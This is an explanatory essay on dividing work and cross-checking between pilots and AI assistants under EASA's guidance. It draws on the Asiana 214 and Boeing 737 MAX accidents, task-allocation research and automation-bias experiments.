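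The third error was the delay in abandoning the landing. The crew knew at about 200 feet that the aircraft was low and slow, but they did not start a go-around until it was below 100 feet. Bramble's possible explanations included role confusion, in which each pilot believed the other was responsible for starting the go-around. He thought inconsistent company policies on who had the authority might have caused this confusion. If that explanation is right, a better display would have changed little, because the pilots already had the information, but a clear rule about who acts could have prevented the error. Because this resource management error was between two people, it belongs to ordinary CRM. If an AI system had replaced one of the pilots, it would be a HAIRM error.

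The NTSB made 27 recommendations after the accident, and those on flying the aircraft roughly follow the same division between design and resource management errors. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) includes calls for a design review of how the 777 controls airspeed and for work on alerts that take account of altitude and engine response as well as speed. Its *Safety Recommendation* (2014) to Asiana concentrates on callouts, the supervision of new instructors, the use of flight directors and more practice in manual flying.

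Training does not clearly belong with either type of error. The NTSB wanted the FAA to require Boeing to provide better autothrottle training, which would address a confusing design by teaching pilots about it. According to AOPA's *'The human must be the boss'*, board members did not appear to agree fully on how far the remedies should go.

### The Boeing 737 MAX: a task for the crew that nobody had tested properly

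Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s.

In each case, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was much higher relative to the airflow than it was. This activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. But if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. On the Lion Air flight this happened more than 20 times in six minutes.

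According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of this kind and counter it at once, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which includes switching off the trim motor that moves it. Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with the FAA's requirements and guidance.

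Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS as "major", which is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". It had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. They saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavier and noticed the nose going down. But Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor behind the movement, so the pilots did not get the other warnings it would cause. On the real flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the speed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit.

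The NTSB compared three flights: the two that crashed and the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, which had the same fault but landed safely. The crews responded differently, and none of their responses matched Boeing's assumptions. On the flight that landed, the captain switched off the trim motor, switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off for good. So recovery was possible with the existing cockpit, though the crew did not respond as promptly as Boeing had assumed.

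MCAS is conventional automation, and its response to the false reading was a system fault, equivalent to an error by an AI. The human error was that the accident pilots did not immediately carry out the stabilizer procedure. This error is largely design-related, because a perfect interface would probably have made it much less likely. The NTSB concluded that systems that show pilots the highest-priority action more clearly would reduce confusion when several alerts sound at once.

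If MCAS had left the trim to the pilots after their first correction, they would not have needed to diagnose the fault to keep control. This division of authority could have removed the need for the procedure, even with the same displays and alerts. The error is therefore both a resource management error and a design-related one, although Boeing could have changed either the division of authority or the displays and alerts when it designed the aircraft.

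The safety assessment also divided work between the crew and the system. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond promptly to an unintended activation, which made them the safeguard against it. But Boeing had not tested the conditions under which they would have to respond, and the pilots had little to prepare them for the task. The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators listed a lack of information on handling the system's failures among the causes.

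EASA has since proposed a structured method for checking such assumptions. According to FlightGlobal, EASA observed in its proposal that most applicants "do not conduct any systematic and structured activity" to show that their assumptions are valid. The same lack of checking could affect an AI assistant. A task allocation pattern may rely on the pilot to catch a bad route proposal, but that is an assumption until someone tests it with realistic distractions.

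### The objection that the division of work is also designed

The main objection to EASA's distinction is that designers also decide how work is divided between the crew and the automation. Boeing decided that MCAS on the 737 MAX would act again after five seconds, and that the 777's autothrottle would not activate automatically in HOLD. In HF-27, EASA itself asks the applicant to *design* the system so that HAIRM errors are less likely. On this view, a HAIRM error is a design-related error in which the fault is in the division of work instead of the display.

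EASA's remedies strengthen the objection, because much of their content could have gone under HF-26. If users don't know which allocation pattern is in force, the applicant should make it clear to them, which will often mean putting it on a display. For communication errors, EASA refers the applicant to objectives about how the system and the user exchange information.

"Design" here covers both the layout of a display and the assignment of tasks. Redrawing the fuel page is separate from giving someone the job of checking the fuel, and a team can do either without the other. The two kinds of error have different causes, and a remedy for one may have no effect on the other.

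The manufacturer also doesn't control the whole division of work. Asiana's policies governed who could start a go-around, and its pilots made or omitted the callouts. Since tasks can be reassigned in flight at Level 2B, the division in force when something goes wrong may be one no designer specified.

I think the reply succeeds, but it supports a weaker distinction than EASA's two headings suggest. The two kinds of error have different causes and different remedies, but one incident can involve both, as the unattended airspeed at San Francisco and the delayed response to MCAS each do. The distinction also doesn't determine who is responsible, since a manufacturer may be to blame for both kinds. It is weakest where users can't see which tasks are theirs, because the remedy for the faulty division of tasks is then a better display.

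The name "design-related" adds to the confusion. "Interface-related" would be more accurate, as long as "interface" includes how the equipment behaves as well as how it looks.

### What a wrong classification costs

Asiana had a chance to deal with the autothrottle problem before the accident. One of its ground instructors knew that the wake-up feature had exceptions and told investigators that he had warned his students, who included the pilot flying at San Francisco. Cox said that the airline neither changed its manuals nor asked Boeing about what the instructor called an "anomaly". This is one instructor's account of one pilot, but it shows the weakness of relying on training to compensate for a confusing design, because the pilot has to remember the warning when the workload is highest.

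The FAA had already "strongly encouraged" Boeing in 2011 to make the wake-up feature available in all modes on another aircraft, the 787, according to Aviation Week's *FAA 'Strongly Encouraged' Autothrottle Change*.

The response to the Lion Air crash also relied on the crew at first. Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered that the 737 MAX flight manual include a description of the effects of a false sensor reading and an instruction to switch off the trim motor and leave it off. Ethiopian 302 crashed four months later, while Boeing was still working on a software change.

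The flight data suggest that the Ethiopian crew did switch off the trim motor, but the aircraft remained out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the column. Shortly before impact, the data were consistent with the motor being on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. Better training might still have helped. According to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, the NTSB and the French investigation agency BEA both suggested that the airline had not trained its pilots adequately in Boeing's recommended measures. But a written procedure was an unreliable safeguard while the design fault remained.

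The opposite mistake is to redesign a display when the fault is in how tasks were allocated. AIN (2014) reported that after the San Francisco accident, Asiana argued that the 777's low-speed alert came too late for a recovery and asked for an aural alert. An earlier alert could have given the crew more time, but it would not have indicated which pilot should start the go-around.

The NTSB's report on the 737 MAX cites research suggesting that competing alerts can narrow pilots' attention and delay their response. A manufacturer that adds an alert to make up for a task that nobody was assigned may therefore create a design-related error without correcting the original one.

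People who classify an error may have a stake in the result. Asiana blamed the autothrottle's logic as well as its crew. Boeing defended the autothrottle's HOLD mode on the principle that pilots should ultimately be in charge. EASA remarks that users often blame a system's design for their errors, so a count based only on users' reports could overstate the share of design-related errors.

Official investigators also disagree about how much emphasis to give crew performance and design. The NTSB (2023) criticised Ethiopia's final report on flight 302 for paying too little attention to human performance. The BEA held that the crew's "inadequate actions" had played a part even before MCAS first activated. John Lauber, a former NTSB member who later worked for Airbus, said the report missed other safety lessons by focusing on Boeing. Indonesia's report on Lion Air 610 was broader, listing nine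 contributing factors that AVweb's *Lion Air* (2019) summarised as a chain of faulty design, poor cockpit resource management and training, and inadequate maintenance.

Some safeguards work regardless of the type of error. In one of EASA's examples, an AI-based system alerts the pilot if the radio frequency hasn't changed as the aircraft enters the busy airspace around an airport. This would help a pilot who had misread the frequency page as well as one who thought the system would make the change. EASA also wants the system to log users' errors so that the applicant can find patterns and improve the system. But an entry that records only "frequency not changed" won't show whether to redesign the frequency page or reassign the task. For that, the log would also need to record who had the task at the time and what the display was showing.

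## Errors in dividing tasks between people and AI

A log can show who was responsible for a task only if the task was assigned. Some tasks are assigned to neither a person nor the AI system, and others are assigned to a pilot who thinks the system is doing them. In both cases the task is not done, even though nobody refused it or did it badly.

### How a task falls between two parties

Suppose a pilot is crossing the Atlantic with a Level 2B assistant, which can take on new tasks in flight.

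1. In the cruise, the pilot tells the system to handle communications for the rest of the flight. The system adds three tasks to its list: answering controllers, reading back their instructions and changing frequency.
2. A passenger collapses and the pilot diverts. The flight now needs an ambulance at the new airport, which the pilot did not have in mind when handing over the radio.
3. To the pilot, calling for an ambulance is part of communications, so it is the system's job. The system's list still has only the three tasks.
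4. Nobody makes the call. Both parties have done everything on their own lists, so no alert sounds, and the pilot discovers the omission at the gate.

EASA describes a related case in its account of omission in task-sharing, where the end user thinks the system will perform a task that the allocation pattern assigns to the end user. Displaying the pattern clearly could correct this mistake, because the pattern already includes the task. A display would not help in the ambulance case, because no version of the pattern mentions an ambulance. The exhaustive list of tasks that EASA asks for under HF-27 would close such gaps, but only for situations the designers foresaw.

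The pilot's understanding of how tasks are divided can also change while the situation stays the same. EASA expects that users who rely heavily on AI may eventually forget to look up information, believing that the AI "has it covered". If an assistant has mentioned the destination weather on fifty flights in a row, the pilot may stop asking for it, even though the assistant was never assigned to report it.

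To keep the division of tasks clear, EASA says that a task can belong to the user or the system but not to both at once, and that each task should be "discrete and complete". Some flying tasks are hard to separate this way. In EASA's example, the system manages speed during a descent, using the throttle and airbrakes, while the pilot manages attitude and trim. But lowering the nose makes an aircraft accelerate, so each party's actions disturb the other's task.

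Responsibility for information can be even harder to divide. In EASA's use case for Boeing's experimental taxiing system, airline staff supply accurate airport maps, the pilots make sure the navigation database uses the current ones, and the system locates the aircraft to load the right map. The pilots also keep up with official notices, which can include temporary closures. The system then plans a route and asks the pilots to approve it. If a taxiway closed that morning, the closure may appear in a notice but not on the map, and a pilot who assumes the route is up to date because the map is could approve a path across the closed taxiway.

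### Fixed and shifting allocation

EASA distinguishes an allocation scheme from an allocation pattern. The scheme is the full set of tasks that could go to either the person or the AI, and the pattern is who has which tasks at a given time. A system that manages altitude might follow one pattern during the cruise, when it only adjusts speed, and another within the same scheme during the initial climb, when it also controls flaps, ailerons and thrust.

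The scheme is fixed at both Level 2A and Level 2B. Pilots can learn the predefined patterns of Level 2A in training, but a dynamic Level 2B pattern may be new to them.

A fixed division of tasks can fail when it no longer suits the situation. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) describes a case involving conventional automation. On 4 November 2010, an engine of Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380, failed after take-off from Singapore, and the debris damaged many other systems. For more than 90 minutes the crew responded to alerts from the aircraft's electronic monitoring system, which lists faults and the actions to take. The system often directed them to repeat the same actions, even as a fuel leak left the aircraft increasingly unbalanced. It was setting the order of work but could not assess the whole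 situation. Eventually the crew took back that task, setting the lists aside and concentrating on what still worked, which gave them a viable plan for landing.

Dynamic allocation is meant to make changes to the division of tasks routine. According to *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022), researchers want it to moderate the operator's mental workload and support situation awareness, and a drop in performance below a threshold could trigger a change. The drawback of this trigger is that it reassigns tasks when the pilot may be least able to absorb the change.

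In a report on adaptive automation, which shifts tasks between operator and machine, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found relatively few guidelines for allocating functions or for designing the details of such systems.

### Changing the pattern in flight: Objective HF-09

Under Objective HF-09, EASA's main provision for dynamic allocation, the applicant should give the system the ability "to modify and/or to accept the modification of" the task allocation pattern, at once or for a short time. Because of the "and/or", a system would seem to comply whether it makes changes itself or only accepts the pilot's.

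The guidance distinguishes between macro and micro adjustments. In a macro adjustment, the pilot might tell the system to take over communications for the rest of the flight. In a micro adjustment, a pilot busy on the radio might ask the system to perform a single check.

Macro adjustments probably carry the greater risk of omission. The limits of "communications" are unclear, as the missing ambulance shows, and an hour later the pilot may not remember exactly what the handover covered. A micro adjustment ends when the system reports its result, but a pilot who is still talking to the controller may treat the check as complete before hearing that result.

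In both of EASA's examples, work passes from the pilot to the system. The reverse transfer is arguably harder to manage, because the pilot has to resume a task without having followed its recent history. EASA does say that both parties must stay "in the loop" and know how much situation awareness the other has. The general framework for human oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly requires a person who takes over from a failing AI to have enough situation awareness for the transfer to be safe.

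HF-09 also shifts some decisions from airlines to manufacturers. Airline policy helps to define what the pilot flying and the pilot monitoring each do, but for collaborative systems EASA expects developers to define the roles. Operators may still customise the system, which could be useful but creates more versions of the task-division pattern. A pilot who changes airline might fly the same aircraft with the same assistant and be wrong about who does what.

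HF-09 and HF-27 are also in some tension. Together they require an exhaustive task list that can change in mid-flight, so the pilot has to know the list and notice each change.

### Giving each task to whoever does it best

A designer first has to decide which tasks the system should have. An early and influential approach came from a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, edited by the American psychologist Paul Fitts. It listed things that people did better than the machines of the time, such as detecting faint signals, improvising and exercising judgement, and things that machines did better, such as responding quickly, computing and repeating routine work. A designer who follows the list gives each task to whichever does it better.

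Some entries are out of date. The human column included perceiving patterns and storing large amounts of information for long periods, which computers now do well. But a designer could fix that by updating the list.

Sidney Dekker and David Woods raised a deeper objection in their 2002 paper *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (the acronym stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"). The method assumes that a machine can replace a person at one task without changing the rest of the work. Dekker and Woods argued that the substitution changes the remaining work and creates new work for people, so designers should concentrate on how people and automation coordinate.

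*Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, Johnson's final report to NASA on work from 2006 to 2010, gives airspeed control as a simple example. When pilots control the speed directly, they read it and adjust it. When the autopilot does this instead, the pilot has to give it a target speed and update the target, for instance after a new instruction from a controller. Setting the target is necessary only because two parties now share the job. Johnson calls this extra work "teamwork", as distinct from the "taskwork" of flying the aircraft.

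The taxiing system also has the pilot monitor it and stay ready to override it instead of steering the aircraft. EASA's use case lists a possible reduction in workload as one benefit, because monitoring replaces active control. If Dekker and Woods are right, monitoring is a different job from steering, and someone needs to test whether it reduces the pilot's workload.

In *Human-AI Teams in Aviation*, Korentsides, Keebler and colleagues (2024) nevertheless revive the list for AI in modified form. They expect a dynamic working relationship to emerge when people and AI combine their strengths, "provided roles are successfully allocated". Meeting that condition is most of the problem, because a list of strengths can suggest whether the pilot or the AI should calculate the fuel, but it doesn't ensure that the pilot knows which of them has the job.

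In *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*, Pham, Ali and colleagues propose replacing fixed roles for controllers and AI with fluid boundaries, so that whichever is more capable at any moment is in control. This is more flexible than a list drawn up in advance, but it still requires choosing the better performer, now repeatedly throughout the shift. Each time, someone or something has to judge which is more capable, and the other party has to learn the result. The paper is a conceptual proposal, so it doesn't show that controllers could keep up with these changes in control.

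The review *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) finds that traditional allocation models are poorly suited to rapidly advancing autonomous systems and that rigid roles may reduce flexibility. Fitts's approach still seems useful for identifying tasks that one party cannot do. But Dekker and Woods's objection applies however capable the machine is. Even if an AI system outperformed the pilot at every task in a diversion, the pilot would still have to direct it and would be accountable for the result.

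### The hidden monitoring task

An authority-responsibility mismatch occurs when the system performs a task but the human remains answerable for it. "Authority" here means being assigned to carry out the task, which is broader than EASA's definition.

When the system controls the airspeed but the pilot is responsible for it, the pilot has to monitor it. This monitoring task is easy to overlook because the allocation pattern may list only "airspeed: system", which looks complete but omits part of the pilot's work.

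A stronger example is Boeing's taxiing system, which reads the taxi clearance back to ground control without separate approval from the crew. The pilots can override the system at any other point, but during the readback they can only listen and correct a mistake afterwards. EASA's use case describes this as partial authority, a feature of Level 2B, but classifies the system as 2A because the rest of the design fits that level better. A system's AI level therefore doesn't reliably show how many mismatches it contains.

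Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm. They also insist that oversight must be deliberate, with named people who are trained for it and explicitly assigned to it. In a cockpit, this would mean listing "monitor airspeed" as a task and assigning it to a specific crew member. That person might still do it poorly, but if no one is assigned, there may be nobody monitoring airspeed.

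### Measuring a division of work

Designers can look for these problems before they draw a single display. Johnson, Feigh and Kim (2011), in *Designing Human-Automation Interaction through Computational Modeling of Cognition*, trace many problems with human-automation interaction to the structure of the work that the two parties share. Pritchett, Kim and Feigh (2014), in *Measuring human-automation function allocation*, set out eight metrics for examining that structure. Johnson's NASA report uses the same eight and explains how to assess them:

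| Metric | What the analyst looks at |
|---|---|
| Workload | How many actions the pilot has to perform, and when they exceed the pilot's capacity |
| Stability of the work environment | The share of actions the pilot could not predict |
| Authority-responsibility mismatch | Tasks the automation performs and the pilot answers for, and the monitoring they create |
| Incoherency | How far the division scatters related tasks between the parties |
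| Interruptive automation | How often the automation interrupts the pilot |
| Boundary conditions | How long the automation operates outside the conditions it can handle |
| Human adaptation | Whether the division still suits a pilot who has less time to plan |
| Mission performance | Thrust used, time to land and air traffic restrictions broken |

Pritchett, Kim and Feigh applied the metrics to simulations of an airliner's descent. The figures below come from Johnson's report, which describes such a simulation in detail. Both the automation and the pilots were computer models, and the automation followed fixed rules, so the study did not test AI.

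The simulated aircraft descended from 31,000 feet to land at Los Angeles. The researchers compared four ways of dividing the work, in a normal descent and in nine variants with a late descent, an unexpected change of route or an unexpected tailwind. They also varied how far ahead the pilot planned and how many actions the pilot could handle at once. There were 360 runs, 90 for each division.

| | Highly automated | Mostly automated | Mixed | Mostly manual |
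|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division of work | Automation receives clearances and manages route and descent | Pilot receives clearances, automation manages route and descent | Automation manages the route, pilot manages the descent | Pilot manages both by setting targets for the autopilot |
| Mismatches | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Pilot actions per flight, with no limit on capacity | 543 | 544 | 902 | 773 |
| Functions wholly with one party | 67% | 71% | 67% | 76% |
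| Interruptions of pilot procedures per flight | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 1.03 |

More automation did not steadily reduce the pilot's work. The mixed division required the most actions because the pilot had to operate the controls for the descent and also monitor the automation on the route. The two highly automated divisions required significantly fewer actions than the mixed one, but their difference from the mostly manual one was not statistically significant. The pilot's remaining work in the highly automated divisions was mostly monitoring.

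When the simulated pilots became too busy, they dropped the monitoring that the mismatches had created. This is worrying, but it happened partly because the researchers gave most monitoring a lower priority than other work. The result shows what would happen if real pilots set the same priorities, but not whether they do.

No division of tasks performed best on every measure. The more automated divisions interrupted the pilot's procedures about once in five flights, compared with about once per flight for the others. In the late-descent scenario, however, the aircraft was more than 400 feet off the planned vertical path for over 40% longer under the more automated divisions. With an unexpected tailwind, it spent longer off the path under the more manual ones.

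The mismatch counts also depend on who is judged responsible for each task. Johnson treats the certified autopilot as responsible for the basic control of heading, airspeed and vertical speed, so these three functions never count as mismatches. EASA, however, holds the end user accountable for the whole operation. Counting the three functions on that basis would raise the totals from 3, 2, 1 and 0 to 6, 5, 4 and 3. The order would stay the same, but even the mostly manual cockpit would have three tasks that the pilot must monitor but does not perform.

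### One diversion, two patterns

Three of these ideas can be applied by hand to the diversion with a sick passenger. The table divides the work into eight tasks, in roughly the order they arise, and shows two ways to assign them. In the first, which follows Fitts, the system handles the data, the calculations and the flying. In the second, which keeps connected tasks together, the system handles everything from gathering weather information to flying the route. The pilots are responsible for all eight tasks in both.

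| Task | Pattern by strengths | Pattern in blocks | What the pilots must check if the system does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find out what care the passenger needs | Pilots | Pilots | Not applicable |
| 2. Gather weather reports and closure notices | System | System | The age of the reports; the notices for the chosen airport |
| 3. Calculate fuel and landing distance | System | System | The fuel against the gauges; the distance against the runway's condition |
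| 4. Choose the airport | Pilots | System | The choice against the passenger's needs |
| 5. Get a clearance from the controller | Pilots | System | The readback |
| 6. Load the new route | System | System | The route against the clearance |
| 7. Fly the new route | System | System | The track; the altitude and speed |
| 8. Arrange an ambulance | Pilots | Pilots | Not applicable |

A mismatch is any task that the system performs. A handover occurs when the next task on the list belongs to the other party. Each item in the last column adds one monitoring task.

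| | Pattern by strengths | Pattern in blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatches | 4 | 6 |
| Handovers | 4 | 2 |
| Added monitoring tasks | 7 | 9 |
| Pilots' own tasks | 4 | 2 |

The block pattern halves the number of handovers, and so the number of times a task can be missed because neither the pilots nor the system takes it on. But it adds two mismatches and two checks. The pilots have eleven things to do under either pattern, although the totals match only because of how finely the table divides the checks. Under the block pattern, nine of the eleven consist of watching the system.

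The totals also count every item equally, although some matter more than others. The pattern that divides tasks by strengths leaves the choice of airport with the people who know what the passenger needs. Under the block pattern, the pilots have to pass that information to the system, which makes one of the pattern's two handovers very important.

If the controller amends the clearance during the diversion, while the aircraft is on its new route, the pattern by strengths needs two extra handovers, from the system to the pilots and back, and one extra check of the loaded route. The block pattern needs no extra handovers but two extra checks, one of the readback and one of the route. The block pattern therefore suits frequent amendments better only if the pilots have time to keep checking.

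A Level 2B system might switch in flight between the two patterns, which differ only in tasks 4 and 5. Suppose the pilots start with the pattern by strengths, then become busy with the cabin and tell the system to pick an airport and take them there, meaning that it should do everything up to landing. The system chooses an airport, loads the route and starts the turn, but does not treat calling the controller as part of the request. The aircraft therefore leaves its cleared route without anyone having told air traffic control.

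If each of eight tasks can go to either a person or the AI, there are 2⁸, or 256, ways to divide them. The crew is now using a division that appears in neither column of the table, so a designer who had compared only the two intended divisions would not have found the error.

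## Cross-checking when one of the checkers is a machine

A cross-check could have caught the missing call to the controller. Aviation pairs people partly so that one can catch what the other misses, and EASA expects a pair with one AI member to check at least as well as two people. Whether the pair meets that standard depends on how often each member misses an error and how often both miss the same one.

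### Why two checks can add up to little more than one

Suppose a pilot and an AI assistant both look for hazards on a diversion route, such as a closed runway or a storm. The AI misses 1 hazard in 100, and the pilot, working alone, misses 1 in 20. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

If the pilot and the AI fail independently, the pilot spots hazards the AI misses as reliably as any others. Both then miss 1/100 × 1/20 of hazards, or 1 in 2,000.

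Now suppose the pilot relies on the AI and looks less carefully when it reports nothing, so the pilot misses 60% of the hazards that the AI misses. The rate at which both fail is the AI's miss rate multiplied by the pilot's miss rate for those hazards. That is 1/100 × 60/100, or 6 in 1,000, which is 12 times the independent rate. Two independent human pilots would do better, at 1/20 × 1/20, or 1 in 400.

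| Who checks | Hazards that nobody catches, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| One pilot alone | 500 |
| The AI alone | 100 |
| The AI and a pilot who relies on it | 60 |
| Two independent pilots | 25 |
| The AI and an independent pilot | 5 |

The pilot who relies on the AI still catches 40 of the AI's 100 misses, and the pair does far better than a pilot alone. But the pair matches two independent pilots only if the pilot misses no more than 25% of what the AI misses.

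Two pilots are not fully independent either, because they learned the same procedures, read the same briefing and are often tired at the same time. If the second pilot misses more than 12% of what the first one misses, the two let more than 60 hazards through and the pilot-AI pair does better. A fair comparison therefore needs to measure both how much two pilots' misses overlap and how much a pilot's misses overlap with the AI's.

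EASA expects AI systems to become more reliable and users to rely on them without fully understanding their limits. In the example, that reliance could cancel out a modest improvement in the AI. If the AI's miss rate fell to 1 in 150 and the pilot then failed to catch 95% of the hazards it missed, 63 hazards in 10,000 would get through, slightly more than before. But if its miss rate halved to 1 in 200, at most 50 would get through, even if the pilot caught none of the hazards it missed. This assumes that the pilot acts on every hazard the AI reports.

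### Other reasons for failing together

Over-reliance is only one reason a pilot and an AI may miss the same problem. If the pilot's chart and the AI draw on the same out-of-date airport database, even a careful, sceptical pilot will still agree with the AI that a closed runway is open. Some hazards are also hard for both to detect, such as an obstacle that fog hides from both the camera and the pilot.

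The same problem arises when the AI checks the pilot. If the pilot enters the wrong landing weight and the AI uses that figure to check the landing distance, the two results will match. Their agreement shows that the arithmetic is right, but not that the aircraft can stop on the runway.

EASA considers independence when it discusses technical safeguards. If an applicant cannot fully explain or assure a model, EASA suggests in Objective SRM-02 monitoring the model's output and falling back on a conventional system when necessary. The applicant may have to show that this protection is sufficiently independent of the AI component. But EASA does not mention independence in its HF-27 guidance on cross-checking between people and AI, although a person can rely too much on the AI or be misled by the same bad data.

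The timing of a check also affects how well it works. In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues describe how Amy Pritchett's group at Penn State simulated a drone delivery service on a computer. Five electric vehicles made 60 flights in a day, and one had a degraded battery that would eventually leave it without enough energy to finish a flight. The researchers tried several forms of monitoring, and none detected the fault perfectly. Accuracy depended on who had which information and when they checked.

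When the simulated agents had too much to do, they made their checks too late to help. Neogi and colleagues point out that a missed check usually goes unnoticed if everything is going well. A crew could therefore stop checking an AI's routes for months and see no consequences until the AI made a serious mistake.

### The automation-bias experiments

In the 1990s, the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier began a series of experiments on automation bias with NASA's Ames Research Center. Their automated aids were not machine-learning systems, so the results do not provide error rates for today's AI. But Skitka and Mosier did measure how often people miss a problem that the machine has also missed, for which the example above used an invented figure.

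*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates. Each used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target on a computer screen. They also watched gauges and a map, and had to press the right button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

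There were 100 events over eight trials. The aid failed to announce six of them, and a participant who missed one of these made an error of omission. For six others, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, so following it was an error of commission. Skitka had told participants that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right.

| Average per participant | With the aid | Without the aid |
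|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

If the participants with the aid had stayed as watchful as those without it, they would have missed, on average, about 0.18 of the six events the aid failed to announce. They missed almost 14 times as many. They still did better overall because the aid was usually right and helped them respond correctly.

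Only one participant followed none of the wrong instructions, while 23% followed all six. Overestimating the aid does not explain this, because participants thought on average that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and waypoints tended to make more errors of both kinds, which suggests that they had mentally reassigned these tasks to the aid.

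Someone who follows a wrong instruction from the aid may never have looked at the gauge, or may have looked but given the aid more weight. Skitka ran further studies with written scenarios to separate these explanations. A cockpit procedure that requires the pilot to look at the gauge would help only in the first case.

Professional pilots made such errors too. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and Heers published an experiment in which pilots of aircraft with electronic displays flew scenarios containing automation failures. The researchers made some pilots more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. This link came from a later analysis, so it may only mean that careful pilots also feel responsible.

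The pilots also tended to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that were not there. A pilot's sincere memory of comparing the AI's advice with the instruments is therefore weak evidence that the pilot did so.

### Whether a second person helped

A second person might notice what the first misses. Skitka tested this with 144 students, who did a shorter version of the same task, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs. In each pair, one student worked the controls while the other helped watch for events and did multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

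In a comparison of pairs and individuals published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31%) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions (54%). Pairs did not differ significantly from individuals on either measure. If each member of a pair had missed 31% of the unannounced events independently, the pair would have missed only about 10%.

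A likely explanation is that both partners relied on the same aid, so both felt reassured when it gave no alert. Skitka also discusses social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. In one earlier study, people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone. The multiplication problems may also have distracted the second student.

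Airline pilots have callouts and years of training that the students lacked. A companion experiment at NASA also found automation bias in two-person crews of professional pilots, but it had no solo pilots for comparison. Together, the studies show that a second person does not guarantee a second independent check on the machine, though they can't show how much a trained second pilot helps.

Teaching students about these errors reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Adding the word "Verify" to the aid's instructions reduced neither.

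### AI that can explain itself

The aid in these experiments could only announce an event and recommend a response. A modern AI assistant can give reasons, which could help the pilot find a mistake. If the assistant recommends an airport because of its long runway, a pilot who has read that the runway is closed will know that the advice is wrong. But a fluent explanation could also make bad advice more convincing.

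Research outside aviation gives some support to this worry. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting the AI's advice, such as by asking for their own answer first. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with explanations alone, but participants liked them less.

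Neither experiment involved pilots or controllers, and both used older AI. Still, the second result fits the reasoning about independence. A pilot who names a diversion airport before seeing the AI's choice has made a separate judgement, and if the AI's choice differs, that is a reason to look again. But the procedure takes time, and the pilot may defer to the AI as soon as the choices differ. It also can't correct an error in data that both used.

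Pechlivanis and colleagues report tests of AI assistants in single-pilot scenarios, including a diversion with little fuel and a loss of communications. Giving the AI a structured request that stated the goal and constraints raised the average score for task success from 2.8 to 4.6. The 64% improvement they cite is the increase in this score, not in the number of tasks completed.

Structured requests were also associated with higher trust and acceptance. That is good when the AI is right, but these results do not show whether pilots would catch a wrong answer. If pilots check less because they trust the AI more, they could get better answers on average but catch fewer of the wrong ones, as happened with Skitka's students.

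### Showing that the new pair is as good as the old one

EASA wants cross-checking between a person and an AI to work at least as well as it does between two people, but it does not say how to measure this or how well two people perform.

The human baseline would be hard to establish. Two pilots may catch nearly every misheard altitude, because they have a fixed routine for it, but they may catch far fewer errors in a fuel plan. They also make checks that appear in no procedure, such as noticing when the other pilot sounds unsure. An applicant who compares only the written checks would leave these out.

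Serious misses are also rare, so a convincing test has to be large. Suppose an applicant wants to show that a pilot and an AI together miss fewer than 1 hazard in 400, the rate for two independent pilots in the example. Even if they miss none, the applicant must test them on about 1,200 hazards to be 95% confident. With four hazards in each simulator session, that means 300 sessions. If they miss one, the test needs about 1,900 hazards.

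A simulator test could still give too favourable a result. Pilots who meet four hazards in an afternoon will probably check more carefully than pilots who see one AI mistake a year. Pilots may also come to rely on the AI only after months of good advice, so a trial with new users could end before the problem appears.

Whether an automated aid is worth using also depends on how serious the errors are. In Skitka's study, students with the aid responded correctly more often across all 100 events than students without it, but much less often on the events the aid missed. If the missed events included a closed runway and the rest were routine frequency changes, the better average would be a poor reason to approve the system.

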